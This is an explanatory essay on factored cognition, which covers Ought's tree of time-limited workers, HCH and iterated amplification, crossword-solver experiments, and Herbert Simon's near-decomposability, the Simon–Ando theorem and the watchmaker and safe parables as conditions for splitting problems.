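# Near-decomposability and hierarchy as conditions for factored cognition

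## What does factored cognition assume about problems?

Factored cognition is a proposal for answering hard questions by splitting them into many small, mostly independent tasks and giving each task to a worker, either a person or an AI model, who sees little of the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, had a project on the idea under way by 2018, motivated by AI safety. If a machine reasons in small steps that a person can follow, the person can supervise the steps as well as the final answer. How well the method works depends as much on the questions as on the workers. Some questions can be split into parts that people can answer separately, but when every part depends on all the others, even good workers may fail.

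Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment about what a person can find out in 15 minutes at a computer. They probably couldn't answer a technical question from an unfamiliar branch of physics, because they wouldn't have time to learn the physics. The person then gets up to 100 assistants of equal ability and motivation, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers seem to arrive at once. Each assistant gets 100 assistants too, and so on. Although nobody works for more than 15 minutes, the first level adds 25 hours of thinking, the second adds 2,500 hours from 10,000 assistants, and the third adds 250,000 hours from a million assistants, which is about 125 years of full-time work.

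What workers may tell one another matters as much as how many there are. In the version Ought presented in May 2018, each worker has an isolated workspace. The worker receives a question, may send out subquestions, and gets back only the answers. Long material, such as a book or a list, comes as a pointer that the worker can open piece by piece. A worker deep in the tree of questions may therefore not know the original question. The scheme needs a steady supply of self-contained subtasks, meaning ones that a worker in that position can do well.

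### HCH and iterated amplification

If the tree of subquestions continues without end, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealisation from the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which a person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with the help of the same machine. Nobody can build HCH, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train towards it, called iterated amplification. A person asks a model a few subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then answers the original question. The model is trained to give that answer directly, and the improved model assists the person in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human answering with access to a model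 M. Each round trains M to imitate Amp(M), and HCH is the ideal case in which M and Amp(M) give the same answers.

The model begins by answering at random. It first learns to answer questions the person can answer alone, then questions that break into those, and so on. Each step requires harder questions to have easier ones as parts. When a question has no such parts, the assistants add nothing, so Amp(M) is no better than M and gives training nothing to improve towards. The same problem causes an infinite regress in HCH, where a person who cannot split the question passes it unchanged to a copy, who does the same, without anyone ever working on it.

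Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model learned the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the problems, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

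### The hypothesis in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that any task can be split repeatedly until each piece is small and self-contained enough for a person to do in a few minutes without knowing what it is for.

Ought pointed out that the tree can carry out any algorithm, since its workers can act as the interpreter of a programming language, one step per workspace. Computing power therefore doesn't limit the tree. To multiply two long numbers, for example, one worker breaks the product into smaller products, others compute those, and the first adds up the results. If the tree fails on a problem, it must be because workers with 15 minutes each could not come up with the right program.

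Ought itself gave a hard case for factored cognition, an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has usually solved dozens of simpler exercises and built up concepts and hunches. Newcomers who each have 15 minutes lack this background, and would have to write down in messages what the reader knows intuitively. Ought's speaker suggested starting with a formal analysis of the relevant passages of the book, but admitted to not knowing quite how to do it.

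The weaker form of the hypothesis allows for failures of this kind, since it requires only that enough tasks can be split into parts for the method to compete with the alternatives, chiefly a single model trained end to end on results. Competitiveness is the right test because the method is meant to improve safety. If splitting tasks reduces ability too much, developers will train their systems end to end instead, and nobody will benefit from the visible steps.

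Christiano and colleagues require even less. They argue that a team of copies can provide a useful training signal if it does any better than one copy, say by 10 percent. The copies need not run in parallel, so the task can have steps that must be done in order. Their example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where one copy can estimate costs, another can look for groups of passengers whom a design serves badly, and a person weighs the findings. They concede that solving pieces independently is often much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. This inefficiency is acceptable because training keeps only the tree's answers and discards the tree itself.

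Decomposition therefore doesn't have to be efficient, but it still has to improve on the model working alone, and it has to do so in every round, with a stronger model each time. A group of novices who divide the work sensibly will probably judge a transit system better than one novice would. It is much less obvious whether a hundred experts who aren't allowed to talk to each other would do better than one expert who can hold the whole design in mind, and the answer will differ from problem to problem.

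### A crossword as an example

A crossword is a small problem whose grid shows its structure. *Dr.Fill* (2014), which describes a crossword-solving program, treats each word as a variable and each crossing as a constraint that both words must have the same letter in the square they share. Solving one clue at a time then decomposes the puzzle, with the clues as subproblems and the grid as the rule for combining their answers.

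The interface between two parts is everything that must pass between them for each to do its work. For two crossing words, it is a single letter. The solver of 1 Across needs only the letter in the shared square and can ignore how the solver of 2 Down found the answer. An interface is narrow if it is small compared with the work inside the parts, as one letter is compared with the work of solving a difficult clue.

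Coupling is the degree to which the right answer to one subproblem depends on the answers to others. *CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Japanese crossword. The clue is for a large painting that covers the wall of a bathhouse. "Mount Fuji" and a word for a painted mural both fit the clue, and both fill four squares in Japanese, so a solver can't choose between them from the clue alone. A crossing answer, the word for indoor school shoes, fixes the third square and rules out "Mount Fuji."

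Words in a crossword are more tightly coupled when more of their letters are shared with crossing words, and grids differ a good deal in how many letters are shared. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026), which describes a program that solves British cryptic crosswords, compares American and British grids. In an American grid, every letter belongs to both an Across word and a Down word. The daily puzzle in the London *Times* leaves 40 to 50 percent of the letters in each word unchecked, meaning that no other word crosses them.

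Chatterjee's experiments also give a rough measure of how self-contained the clues are. Given a clue and no crossing letters, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 71 percent of 463 clues and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about 80 percent, so most clues can be solved without the letters they share with other clues. When the program retried 71 clues that had failed without letters, this time supplying the letters found so far, 63 were solved. Some of them would have been solved on a second attempt even without the letters, since many of the failures were only timeouts. Success rates were also higher when more letters were known. Three models solved between 31 and 56 percent of clues with one crossing letter known, and between 81 and 94 percent with three. These were different clues, and many of those with more letters also came with a list of matching dictionary words, so the letters alone do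 not account for the whole difference.

A local check, which the bathhouse clue lacks, lets a solver tell whether one subproblem is solved correctly before finishing the whole. Cryptic clues often contain one because they describe the answer twice, once by a definition and once by wordplay. An example is Chatterjee's clue for a four-letter Down word, "Note invested in aluminium raised capital". The note is MI and the symbol for aluminium is AL. Putting MI inside AL gives AMIL, which "raised" reverses to LIMA, a capital. A solver who reaches LIMA by both the definition and the wordplay hardly needs the crossing words to confirm it.

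Crossing letters are an imperfect substitute because they test only whether two answers agree, and two wrong answers can agree. Saxton-Knight and colleagues gave 11 model configurations the same clues twice, once as a list with word lengths and once with the grid as well. With the grid, the share of crossings where the answers agreed rose by 9.7 percentage points, but the share of answers that matched the published solution rose by only 2.8 points.

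Errors can also spread through this narrow interface. An early version of Chatterjee's program wrote each answer into the grid as soon as a model returned it, so a wrong answer that came back early put wrong letters into every word that crossed it. On one clue, two models proposed REPOSITED where the answer was its anagram REDEPOSIT. Later answers overwrote some of the shared squares, leaving the non-word REDOPISET in the grid, which the program had marked as solved. Chatterjee then made the program wait for a whole round of answers and remove the whole of any contradicted word. In a replay of 135 daily runs, this cut the number of wrong entries from 10 to 4.

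Suppose someone leaves a half-filled crossword on a train and a stranger picks it up. This is a handoff, in which one worker passes unfinished work to another in summary form. The stranger can see the letters but not which ones were guesses. Ought later tried such handoffs with programmers, who had ten minutes each.

### Splitting the system, the search and the work

"Splitting a problem" can mean splitting the system the problem is about, splitting the search for a solution, or splitting the work among several workers. People often treat these as the same, but a problem that can be split in one of these ways can't always be split in the others.

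In a crossword, the system is the grid and its constraints. If only two words join the top left corner to the rest, the corner is a weakly coupled part no matter who solves the puzzle or how. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, called a system nearly decomposable when the elements within each part interact strongly and the parts interact weakly, but not negligibly, with one another. His theorem is about how such a system behaves and does not involve a solver.

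In a search, the solver does not yet know the answers, and partial results change what is worth trying next. *Non-universality for Crossword Puzzle Percolation* (2024) models this with a process in which each solved word raises the chance of solving the words that cross it, and the solver goes over the grid repeatedly until no more words can be solved. Splitting a search where the parts of the system interact weakly works well if the solver can see where those places are. A crossword grid shows them before any clue is solved, but a mathematician with an open conjecture may learn which lemmas matter only after months on the wrong ones. Ready-made splits exist mostly where people have done the same kind of task many times. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods for language models, recommends human-designed splits for tasks with known processes, such as software development,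 with its sequence of design, coding, review and testing.

The division of work determines who does what and who may talk to whom. One person solving a puzzle corner by corner divides the search but not the work. In *Jigsaw percolation*, Brummitt, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) represent the problem and the workers as separate networks over the same group of people. Each person holds one piece of a puzzle. A "puzzle graph" records which pieces fit together, and a "people graph" records who knows whom. Two clusters of people merge only if someone in one cluster knows someone in the other and a piece from one fits a piece from the other. The group solves the puzzle if everyone ends up in one cluster.

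How much the members must talk depends heavily on the shape of the puzzle. Suppose each pair of people in a group of *n* know each other at random with probability *p*. If every piece fits one central piece, the group needs only a connected network, which takes a *p* of about (log *n*)/*n*. If the pieces form a ring, so that each fits just two others, the group has an even chance of success only when *p* is at least 1/(27 log *n*). For a million people, that means about 14 acquaintances each for the puzzle with a centre and more than 2,600 each for the ring. The model greatly simplifies collaboration, but it shows that the number of connections between pieces does not determine how much the workers must communicate, since the ring has only one more connection than the puzzle with a centre.

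In Ought's tree, who can talk to whom is fixed in advance. Workers talk to the person above them and the assistants below, and never to their neighbours, so any information that links two neighbouring subquestions has to pass through the person who asked both. In one *Times* crossword grid that Chatterjee analysed, 60 squares belong to two words each. A person who gave every clue to a separate assistant would have 60 agreements to check, and each disagreement would require new questions to at least one of the two assistants, out of a budget of 100 questions and 15 minutes. Factored cognition therefore requires that the system be weakly coupled, that someone find where the coupling is weak before the problem is solved, and that each worker be able to manage with only the information in the question.

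Dividing the work can also help for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the problem. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve a whole championship cryptic crossword from a single prompt. It made no errors in Chatterjee's 21 test runs, with a median time of four and a half minutes, so splitting the puzzle into clues could not have improved its accuracy there. But when Chatterjee entered the divided system at the *Times* championship that October, its main model slowed down badly in the final and timed out on 23 of the 30 clues in the opening round. The other models supplied 17 of the 30 answers, and the system finished without a mistake, more than three minutes ahead of the human champion.

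## What is a nearly decomposable system?

Factored cognition needs problems whose parts interact weakly, and the standard account of weak interaction is Herbert Simon's. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) observed that many complex systems in physics, biology and society are hierarchies. By hierarchy he meant a system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, down to some lowest level. No part needs to command another for a system to count as a hierarchy in this sense. For example, cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and words form sentences and sentences form paragraphs. The lowest level depends on the purpose, so an astronomer may treat a whole star as one elementary unit.

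Systems made of parts within parts differ in how strongly the parts affect one another. Simon illustrated this with a gas. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible next to the forces that hold each molecule together, so a physicist can treat each molecule as if it were alone. Simon called such a system decomposable. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules start to matter but remain much weaker than the forces inside them, making the system nearly decomposable.

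He summed up the behaviour of such systems in two propositions. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others, but only "in an aggregate way". Its behaviour depends on an overall figure for each of the other parts and hardly at all on the detail inside them.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's main illustration, which he took from an earlier paper with the economist Albert Ando, is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

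A matrix can describe the building. Its rows and columns both list the cubicles, and each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of difference in their temperatures. Simon gave a hypothetical matrix for three rooms, A, B and C, which contain eight cubicles in total. The table summarizes, room by room, the entries for pairs of cubicles that share a wall. The entries for all other pairs are zero.

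| | Room A (three cubicles) | Room B (two cubicles) | Room C (three cubicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Room A** | 100 | 1 or 2 | no shared wall |
| **Room B** | 1 or 2 | 100 | 1 or 2 |
| **Room C** | no shared wall | 1 or 2 | 100 |

Because the full matrix lists the cubicles of each room together, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon called a matrix nearly decomposable if someone can arrange it this way, with no entry outside the blocks larger than some small number ε (epsilon). Here ε is 2, while the large numbers inside the blocks are 100. Listing the same cubicles in a random order would scatter the large numbers over the matrix, and the reader would first have to find the rooms. Algorithms that search a matrix for blocks can do this.

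Once the temperature inside each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the whole building behaves from then on. This is the original narrow interface, because anyone working out the temperature of the other rooms needs only one number from each room, however many cubicles it has.

### A worked case with four cubicles

Take two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat flows with a coefficient of 1 between the two cubicles of a room, and with a coefficient of 0.01 between every pair of cubicles in different rooms. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the temperatures in the first room and *T*₃ and *T*₄ those in the second, *T*₁ changes at the rate

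(*T*₂ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₃ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₄ − *T*₁).

The other three cubicles follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for *T*₂ from the one for *T*₁ shows that *T*₁ − *T*₂ shrinks at a rate of 2.02 times its own size per unit of time, and the same holds for *T*₃ − *T*₄. Averaging the equations within each room shows that the difference between the two room averages shrinks at 0.04 times its size. Differences inside a room therefore fade about fifty times as fast as differences between rooms.

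Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in the first room and at 20 and 0 in the second. The room averages are then 20 and 10. After time *t*, the cubicles in each room differ by 20e^(−2.02*t*), and the room averages differ by 10e^(−0.04*t*). The table shows the resulting temperatures, and those for two perfectly insulated rooms and for two rooms with a much stronger link of 0.5.

| Time | Link between rooms | *T*₁ | *T*₂ | *T*₃ | *T*₄ |
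|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | none | 20.18 | 19.82 | 10.18 | 9.82 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 19.79 | 19.44 | 10.56 | 10.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15.12 | 15.07 | 14.93 | 14.88 |
| 100 | none | 20.00 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 15.09 | 15.09 | 14.91 | 14.91 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |

With the weak link, the temperature difference inside each room has fallen from 20 degrees to 0.35 by time 2, while the difference between the rooms' averages has only fallen from 10 to 9.23. Someone who ignored the other room would be wrong by less than 0.4 degrees at time 2, but by almost 5 degrees at time 100.

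One thermometer per room works well from about time 2. Even the least representative readings at that time, from the warmer cubicle of the first room and the cooler cubicle of the second, differ by 9.58 degrees, while the room averages differ by 9.23. Using those readings to forecast the gap at time 100 gives an error of less than a hundredth of a degree. At time 0, however, thermometers in the 10-degree cubicle of the first room and the 20-degree cubicle of the second would make the second room seem warmer, although its average is 10 degrees lower.

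With a link of 0.5, temperature differences inside the rooms fade at a rate of 3 and differences between them at a rate of 2. By the time the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature, the two rooms have nearly evened out too, so there is never a period in which each room has a temperature of its own. At time 0.5, the four cubicles are at 19.07, 14.61, 15.39 and 10.93 degrees, so a thermometer in the second cubicle and another in the third would show the warmer room as the cooler one. The room averages still follow a simple equation, but a single thermometer can't measure them.

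Many weak links can together have as much effect as a few strong ones. Suppose the building has 100 rooms of two cubicles each, with a coefficient of 0.01 between every pair of cubicles in different rooms. No single link between rooms is stronger than before, but each cubicle now has 198 of them. Their combined strength is 1.98, almost twice that of the link to the other cubicle in the same room. Differences inside the rooms now fade at a rate of 3.98 and differences between rooms at a rate of 2, so most of the separation between the two rates is gone. In a problem with many parts, the combined effect of the other parts on each part must therefore be small, as well as the effect of any single one.

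### The Simon–Ando theorem

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved that a system with a nearly decomposable matrix behaves like the building. They represented it as a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, overlaid with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. The theorem gave economists a justification for their common practice of studying one market and ignoring its weak links to the rest of the economy.

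Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, explains the theorem for systems that jump at random between states. The row *x*(*t*) gives the probability of each state at time *t*, and the matrix *Q* gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*)*Q*. Courtois writes *Q* as *Q*\* + ε*C*, where *Q*\* describes the blocks as if they were separate and ε*C* is the small correction that links them.

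The behaviour of such a system is a sum of patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by a fixed number, one of the eigenvalues of the matrix. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at every step, and a pattern with eigenvalue 1 is permanent. When the blocks are completely separate, each has one permanent pattern, which is its own equilibrium, and its other patterns die away. Adding weak links between the blocks leaves one eigenvalue at exactly 1, which belongs to the equilibrium of the whole system. The other eigenvalues that were 1 drop just below it, so their patterns fade very slowly. The rest shift slightly but stay well below 1, so their patterns fade quickly. In the building with four cubicles, the corresponding decay rates are 0 for the overall average, 0.04 for the difference between the rooms, and 2.02 for the difference inside each room.

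Ando and Simon proved two results about these patterns. When ε is small enough, the quickly fading patterns are almost the same as they would be without the weak links, so each block at first behaves as if it were alone. In the slowly fading patterns, the states inside each block keep nearly the same proportions as in that block's own equilibrium, so one number can stand for the whole block. The second result is more surprising, because by the time the slow patterns dominate, the weak links have had long enough to move the system far from where separate blocks would be.

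The system therefore goes through four stages. Each block moves towards its own equilibrium, then reaches it. The blocks then drift together towards a common equilibrium, each keeping its internal balance, and finally reach it. The time the blocks need to settle does not depend on ε, but a small enough ε can delay the common drift by any amount. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes the same process through repeated multiplication of the matrix by itself. After fairly few steps, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical, so the block in which the system started still matters but the exact state does not. Much later, the starting block stops mattering too.

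The same reasoning applies to blocks made of smaller blocks, which gives a hierarchy with several levels. Each level starts to drift once the level below has settled. Simon thought something similar was probably true of organisations, where senior executives plan further ahead than junior ones and deal with one another less often.

Ando and the economist Franklin Fisher extended the theorem to systems in which one block strongly influences another but is only weakly influenced in return. Work done in stages has this form if later stages rarely require changes to earlier ones. Specialists use "nearly decomposable" only for this mostly one-way case and call Simon's case "nearly completely decomposable".

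### How large is the error?

The theorem guarantees that a small enough ε exists for any standard of accuracy, but it does not show how small ε must be for a particular system. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed that the accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on the blocks themselves, including how close each block is to splitting into smaller ones. For example, if a thick partition divides a room, the two halves take so long to reach the same temperature that heat from the neighbouring rooms changes both before they do.

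For a given system, the error of this approximation is of order ε (Truffet, 1997, *Near Complete Decomposability*), so halving a small coupling roughly halves the error. Courtois also derived a way to compute estimates with an error of order ε², and others have found methods whose error shrinks with still higher powers of ε.

These results assume that the aggregate system contains the right figure for each block. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, analyse an example of Courtois's with eight states in three blocks. From any state, the system has at most one chance in a thousand of leaving its block at the next step. They bound the long-run share of time the system spends in each block without using the balance of states inside the blocks. For the first block, the bounds are 16 and 37 percent, and the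 true share is about 22 percent.

The limits are this wide because the flow between blocks depends on the balance of states inside them. The chance of moving to the second block is 0.0009 from two of the three states in the first block and 0.0003 from the other. Weighting the states by the equilibrium inside each block, as the theorem suggests, gives an estimate of 22.25 percent for the first block, which matches the exact answer to two decimal places. One number per block is therefore enough here, but only if it reflects that balance.

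Small mistakes about the links between blocks can also matter a great deal. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found that the long-run state of weakly coupled systems is quite sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, although the resulting error is not arbitrary. For example, if a system has two blocks and the chance of leaving each is 0.001 per step, it spends half its time in each. If the chance of leaving the first block is 0.002 instead, the system spends only a third of its time there, so a change of 0.001 in one probability moves the answer by about 17 percentage points.

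The heat example doesn't show this sensitivity because heat flows equally easily in both directions. The four cubicles always end up at 15 degrees, however weak the link between the rooms, and its strength affects only how long that takes. When the links are not symmetrical, their exact strengths also determine where the system ends up, even if they are all very weak.

Errors can also build up over time. Michel and Siegle (2025), in *Formal error bounds for the state space reduction of Markov chains*, split the error of a simplified model into an initial error, from summarising the starting state, and a dynamic error, from simplifying each step. If the simplification adds at most δ per step, then the total error after *k* steps is at most the initial error plus *k*δ. The actual error may be much smaller, but a summary that is accurate enough for ten steps may not be accurate enough for a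 thousand.

### How common are such systems?

Simon warned that near-decomposability is a strong property. He wrote that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems have it, and the smaller ε is, the fewer qualify. But he thought such systems are far from rare in nature, for two reasons. He argued, with a parable of two watchmakers, that complex systems that evolve from simple ones will tend to be hierarchies. He also observed near-decomposability in chemistry and in organisations. Covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10, so setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond makes molecules the parts. In organisations, most people deal regularly with only a few others, partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time.

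Simon generalised these observations into what he called the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description of reality can leave out nearly all possible interactions. The case of the 100 rooms shows why it matters that most possible links are absent, not just weak.

He first wrote that "at least some kinds" of hierarchic systems are nearly decomposable, but by the end of the discussion he was saying this of hierarchies in general. His examples support only the weaker claim. He also named consumption as an important exception. The economy looks nearly decomposable because the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. In the building, it would be like a corridor with an open door to every room. A project can have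 the same problem with a shared budget that everyone draws on. Handing the budget to one worker as a separate subtask does not isolate it, since every other worker's answer changes with it.

Simon also worried that complex systems without a hierarchic structure may largely escape human understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He therefore left open whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they fail to see the parts that aren't. The evolutionary argument persuaded him that the first explanation is "at least half the truth".

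The worry applies to factored cognition because textbook examples of problems that split well come from problems people have already solved. If people solve the easily split problems first, the open questions they most want help with may be less decomposable than the examples suggest.

Paul Cilliers, a philosopher at the University of Stellenbosch, raised a different objection in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*. He agreed that complex systems have a hierarchic structure but thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections cutting across the hierarchy are unimportant. Those connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. Cilliers suggested thinking of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. This gives no way to tell which description applies to a given system, but nonlinearity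 is a real limit on the theorem, which is about linear systems.

A weak link between rooms can still have a large effect. Suppose one cubicle has a sprinkler that opens at 60 degrees, and the cubicle would have peaked at 59.9 without any heat from the next room. If heat coming through the wall adds a fifth of a degree, the sprinkler floods the room, even though the wall insulates as well as before.

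### From heat to arguments

Reasoning contains many such thresholds, so how well Simon's theory carries over depends on how the answers to the parts combine. It carries over well when the answers are estimates to be added up. For example, the cost of a transit system is the sum of the costs of track, vehicles, staff and so on, and a different person can estimate each. These estimates are slightly dependent, since the price of steel affects both track and vehicles. But if ignoring such connections changes each estimate only a little, the total is off by no more than the sum of those changes.

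A choice between two options is more sensitive to small errors. Suppose two designs score 70 and 69 points when people assess their parts separately, and ignoring the interactions between parts may have shifted each score by up to one point. The ranking is then unreliable, because the gap would need to be more than two points, the sum of the two possible errors. But even if the ranking is wrong, the chosen design is at most one point worse than the other.

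Missing a single link between two parts of a proof can make the whole proof fail. Suppose one person proves a lemma for all numbers greater than zero, and another, working from a short summary that omits this condition, applies it to a case where the number is zero. The proof fails, even if the two pieces of work run to fifty pages each and have no other connection. Heat that leaks through a wall mixes with the heat already in the room, so a small leak has a small effect. A false premise doesn't average out in this way. Small coupling between two parts of an argument, measured by how often or how much they interact, therefore doesn't guarantee a small error.

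The crossword clue about the bathhouse painting also combines a narrow interface with strong coupling, on a smaller scale, because a single crossing letter rules out "Mount Fuji". In the building, people can ignore the other rooms for a while because heat leaks slowly, and later they need only one number from each. A crossword solver who ignores the crossing word even briefly may write in the wrong answer, but still needs only one letter from it. Simon's long-run proposition, that a summary of each part can be enough, is therefore more useful for factored cognition than his short-run proposition, that each part can be treated separately.

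The theorem can be used to choose a summary because the parts of the system settle into equilibrium. Courtois used this in designing computers. He could calculate which parts of a computer system to group together from how fast each part worked and how often jobs moved between them. He conjectured that designers could often use the same criteria to divide the software into levels, so that they could work out the performance of the lower levels before designing the higher ones. An argument has no such measurable rates, and the details of a subquestion do not settle into an average while someone works on it, so a person has to judge which details will be needed for the other subquestions.

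Simon gave an example of what a badly chosen summary loses. People asked to draw a face usually start with the outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then the details of each, such as pupils and lashes. This hierarchy can represent relations among the main features and within each feature, but not between a detail of one feature and a detail of another. Simon thought that losing these relations largely explains the difference between a child's drawing and a trained artist's. Ought's tree of workers similarly loses a connection between details in two assistants' work unless the person above them happens to ask both about it.

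## Why does hierarchy make hard problems easier?

Near-decomposability concerns how an existing system behaves, but hierarchy also affects how long it takes to build a system or solve a problem. Simon explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when the phone rings he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

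Simon estimated the difference by assuming a 0.01 chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), and Tempus only one. Each interruption undoes about 100 parts of Tempus's work and about 5 of Hora's, so Tempus loses 20 times as much. Tempus completes only about 44 attempts in a million, while Hora completes nine in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per assembly. Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

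### The exact calculation

This estimate is about twice too high, because it charges Hora five parts per attempt when nine attempts in ten run to all ten parts. An exact calculation counts placements, including those that come to nothing. Let *E*(*n*) be the average number of placements needed to finish a run of *n* parts, and *p* the chance of an interruption at each placement. The watchmaker has to get *n* − 1 parts in place, add one more, and with probability *p* start again from nothing:

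*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + *pE*(*n*).

Since *E*(0) = 0, the solution is *E*(*n*) = ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*. With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.57 for each assembly and about 1,170 for all 111, so Tempus needs nearly 2,000 times as many. Simon's conclusion still holds after the correction, because Tempus's work grows exponentially with the number of parts, while Hora's grows only in proportion to it.

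The size of the advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings.

| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus's placements | Hora's placements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |

If the phone never rings, Hora is the slower of the two, because he has to place every subassembly as well as every part. He gains only if interruptions come more often than about once in 5,000 placements. Very small subassemblies don't help him either, because joining two things at a time would take 999 joins and about 2,030 placements, compared with 1,174 placements for groups of ten.

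Workers in Ought's scheme have 15 minutes each, a limit that acts like the phone calls that interrupt the watchmakers. No worker can finish a long piece of reasoning in that time, so each piece has to be small enough to finish and must not need redoing when someone else takes it up. The same arithmetic applies to very long tasks done by language models, where each step carries a small chance of error. But unlike Tempus, who can see that his watch has fallen apart, a worker who has made a mistake may pass it on without knowing.

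Separate workers can also finish faster than Hora, who builds his subassemblies one after another. A hundred workers could build the small ones at the same time, ten could then combine those into larger ones, and one could finish the watch, so it would take three rounds. Simon used the parable mainly to explain evolution, where many assemblies also form at once, and he estimated a time proportional to the number of levels. He warned against taking the numbers seriously for that purpose, although he thought the model understated the advantage. He argued that the important factor is the number of stable intermediate forms between the elements and the whole. Alexander's empire had such forms, and when he died it broke up into some of the larger states that he and his father had combined, instead of disintegrating completely.

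### The safe that clicks

Hora already knows how to make a watch, whereas someone with a hard question has to search for the answer. Simon's example is opening a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. There are 100^10 combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly will need half that number on average, or fifty billion billion trials. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 trials each, and open the safe after about 500.

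The clicking safe is easier to open because the click gives a local check on each dial. Having parts can't explain the difference, since both safes have ten dials. Assigning each dial of the silent safe to a different burglar wouldn't help, because none of them could tell when to stop turning.

The length of the search depends on the smallest group of dials that can be checked separately. If the safe clicked only when both dials of a pair were right, each of the five pairs would take about 5,000 trials, for a total of 25,000. If it clicked only when all five dials in a group were right, the total would be ten billion. Dividing a question into pieces too small to check separately therefore does not shorten the search, even if the smaller pieces look more manageable.

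An unreliable click can still shorten the search considerably. Suppose each of the ten dials clicks at one wrong setting as well as the right one. The burglar can test all 100 settings on each dial, then try the handle on the 1,024 combinations of settings that clicked, which takes about 1,500 trials on average in total. But if ten settings on each dial click, ten billion combinations remain, and the burglar has to try half of them on average. A weak local check therefore leaves most of the work to whoever combines the answers, who also needs a reliable test of the whole.

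Simon compared proving a theorem to finding a path through a maze. A partial result that a person can recognise as progress serves the same purpose as a click or a stable subassembly, because the person can use it to choose which paths to continue. The wordplay in a cryptic crossword clue gives the solver this kind of click. Simon said that experience with similar problems also guides the search, but Ought's participants lack that experience when they start in the middle of a textbook.

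### Subgoals and the order of solving them

The clicking safe also lets the burglar leave each dial alone once it is right. Most problems don't allow this, and the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Simon, shows where the difference matters.

The program used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new subgoal, and the method repeats for that subgoal. For example, a traveller who wants to be in a distant city can reduce the distance by flying. Flying requires being at the airport, so getting there becomes the subgoal, and a taxi will reduce that smaller distance.

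The method works through a list of subgoals one at a time. Korf (1985) pointed out in *Macro-Operators* that it needs an order in which the solver never has to undo an earlier subgoal to achieve a later one. He called subgoals with such an order serializable. In a 1987 classification, he also distinguished independent subgoals, such as setting each dial of the clicking safe, where work on one doesn't affect the others and the order makes no difference.

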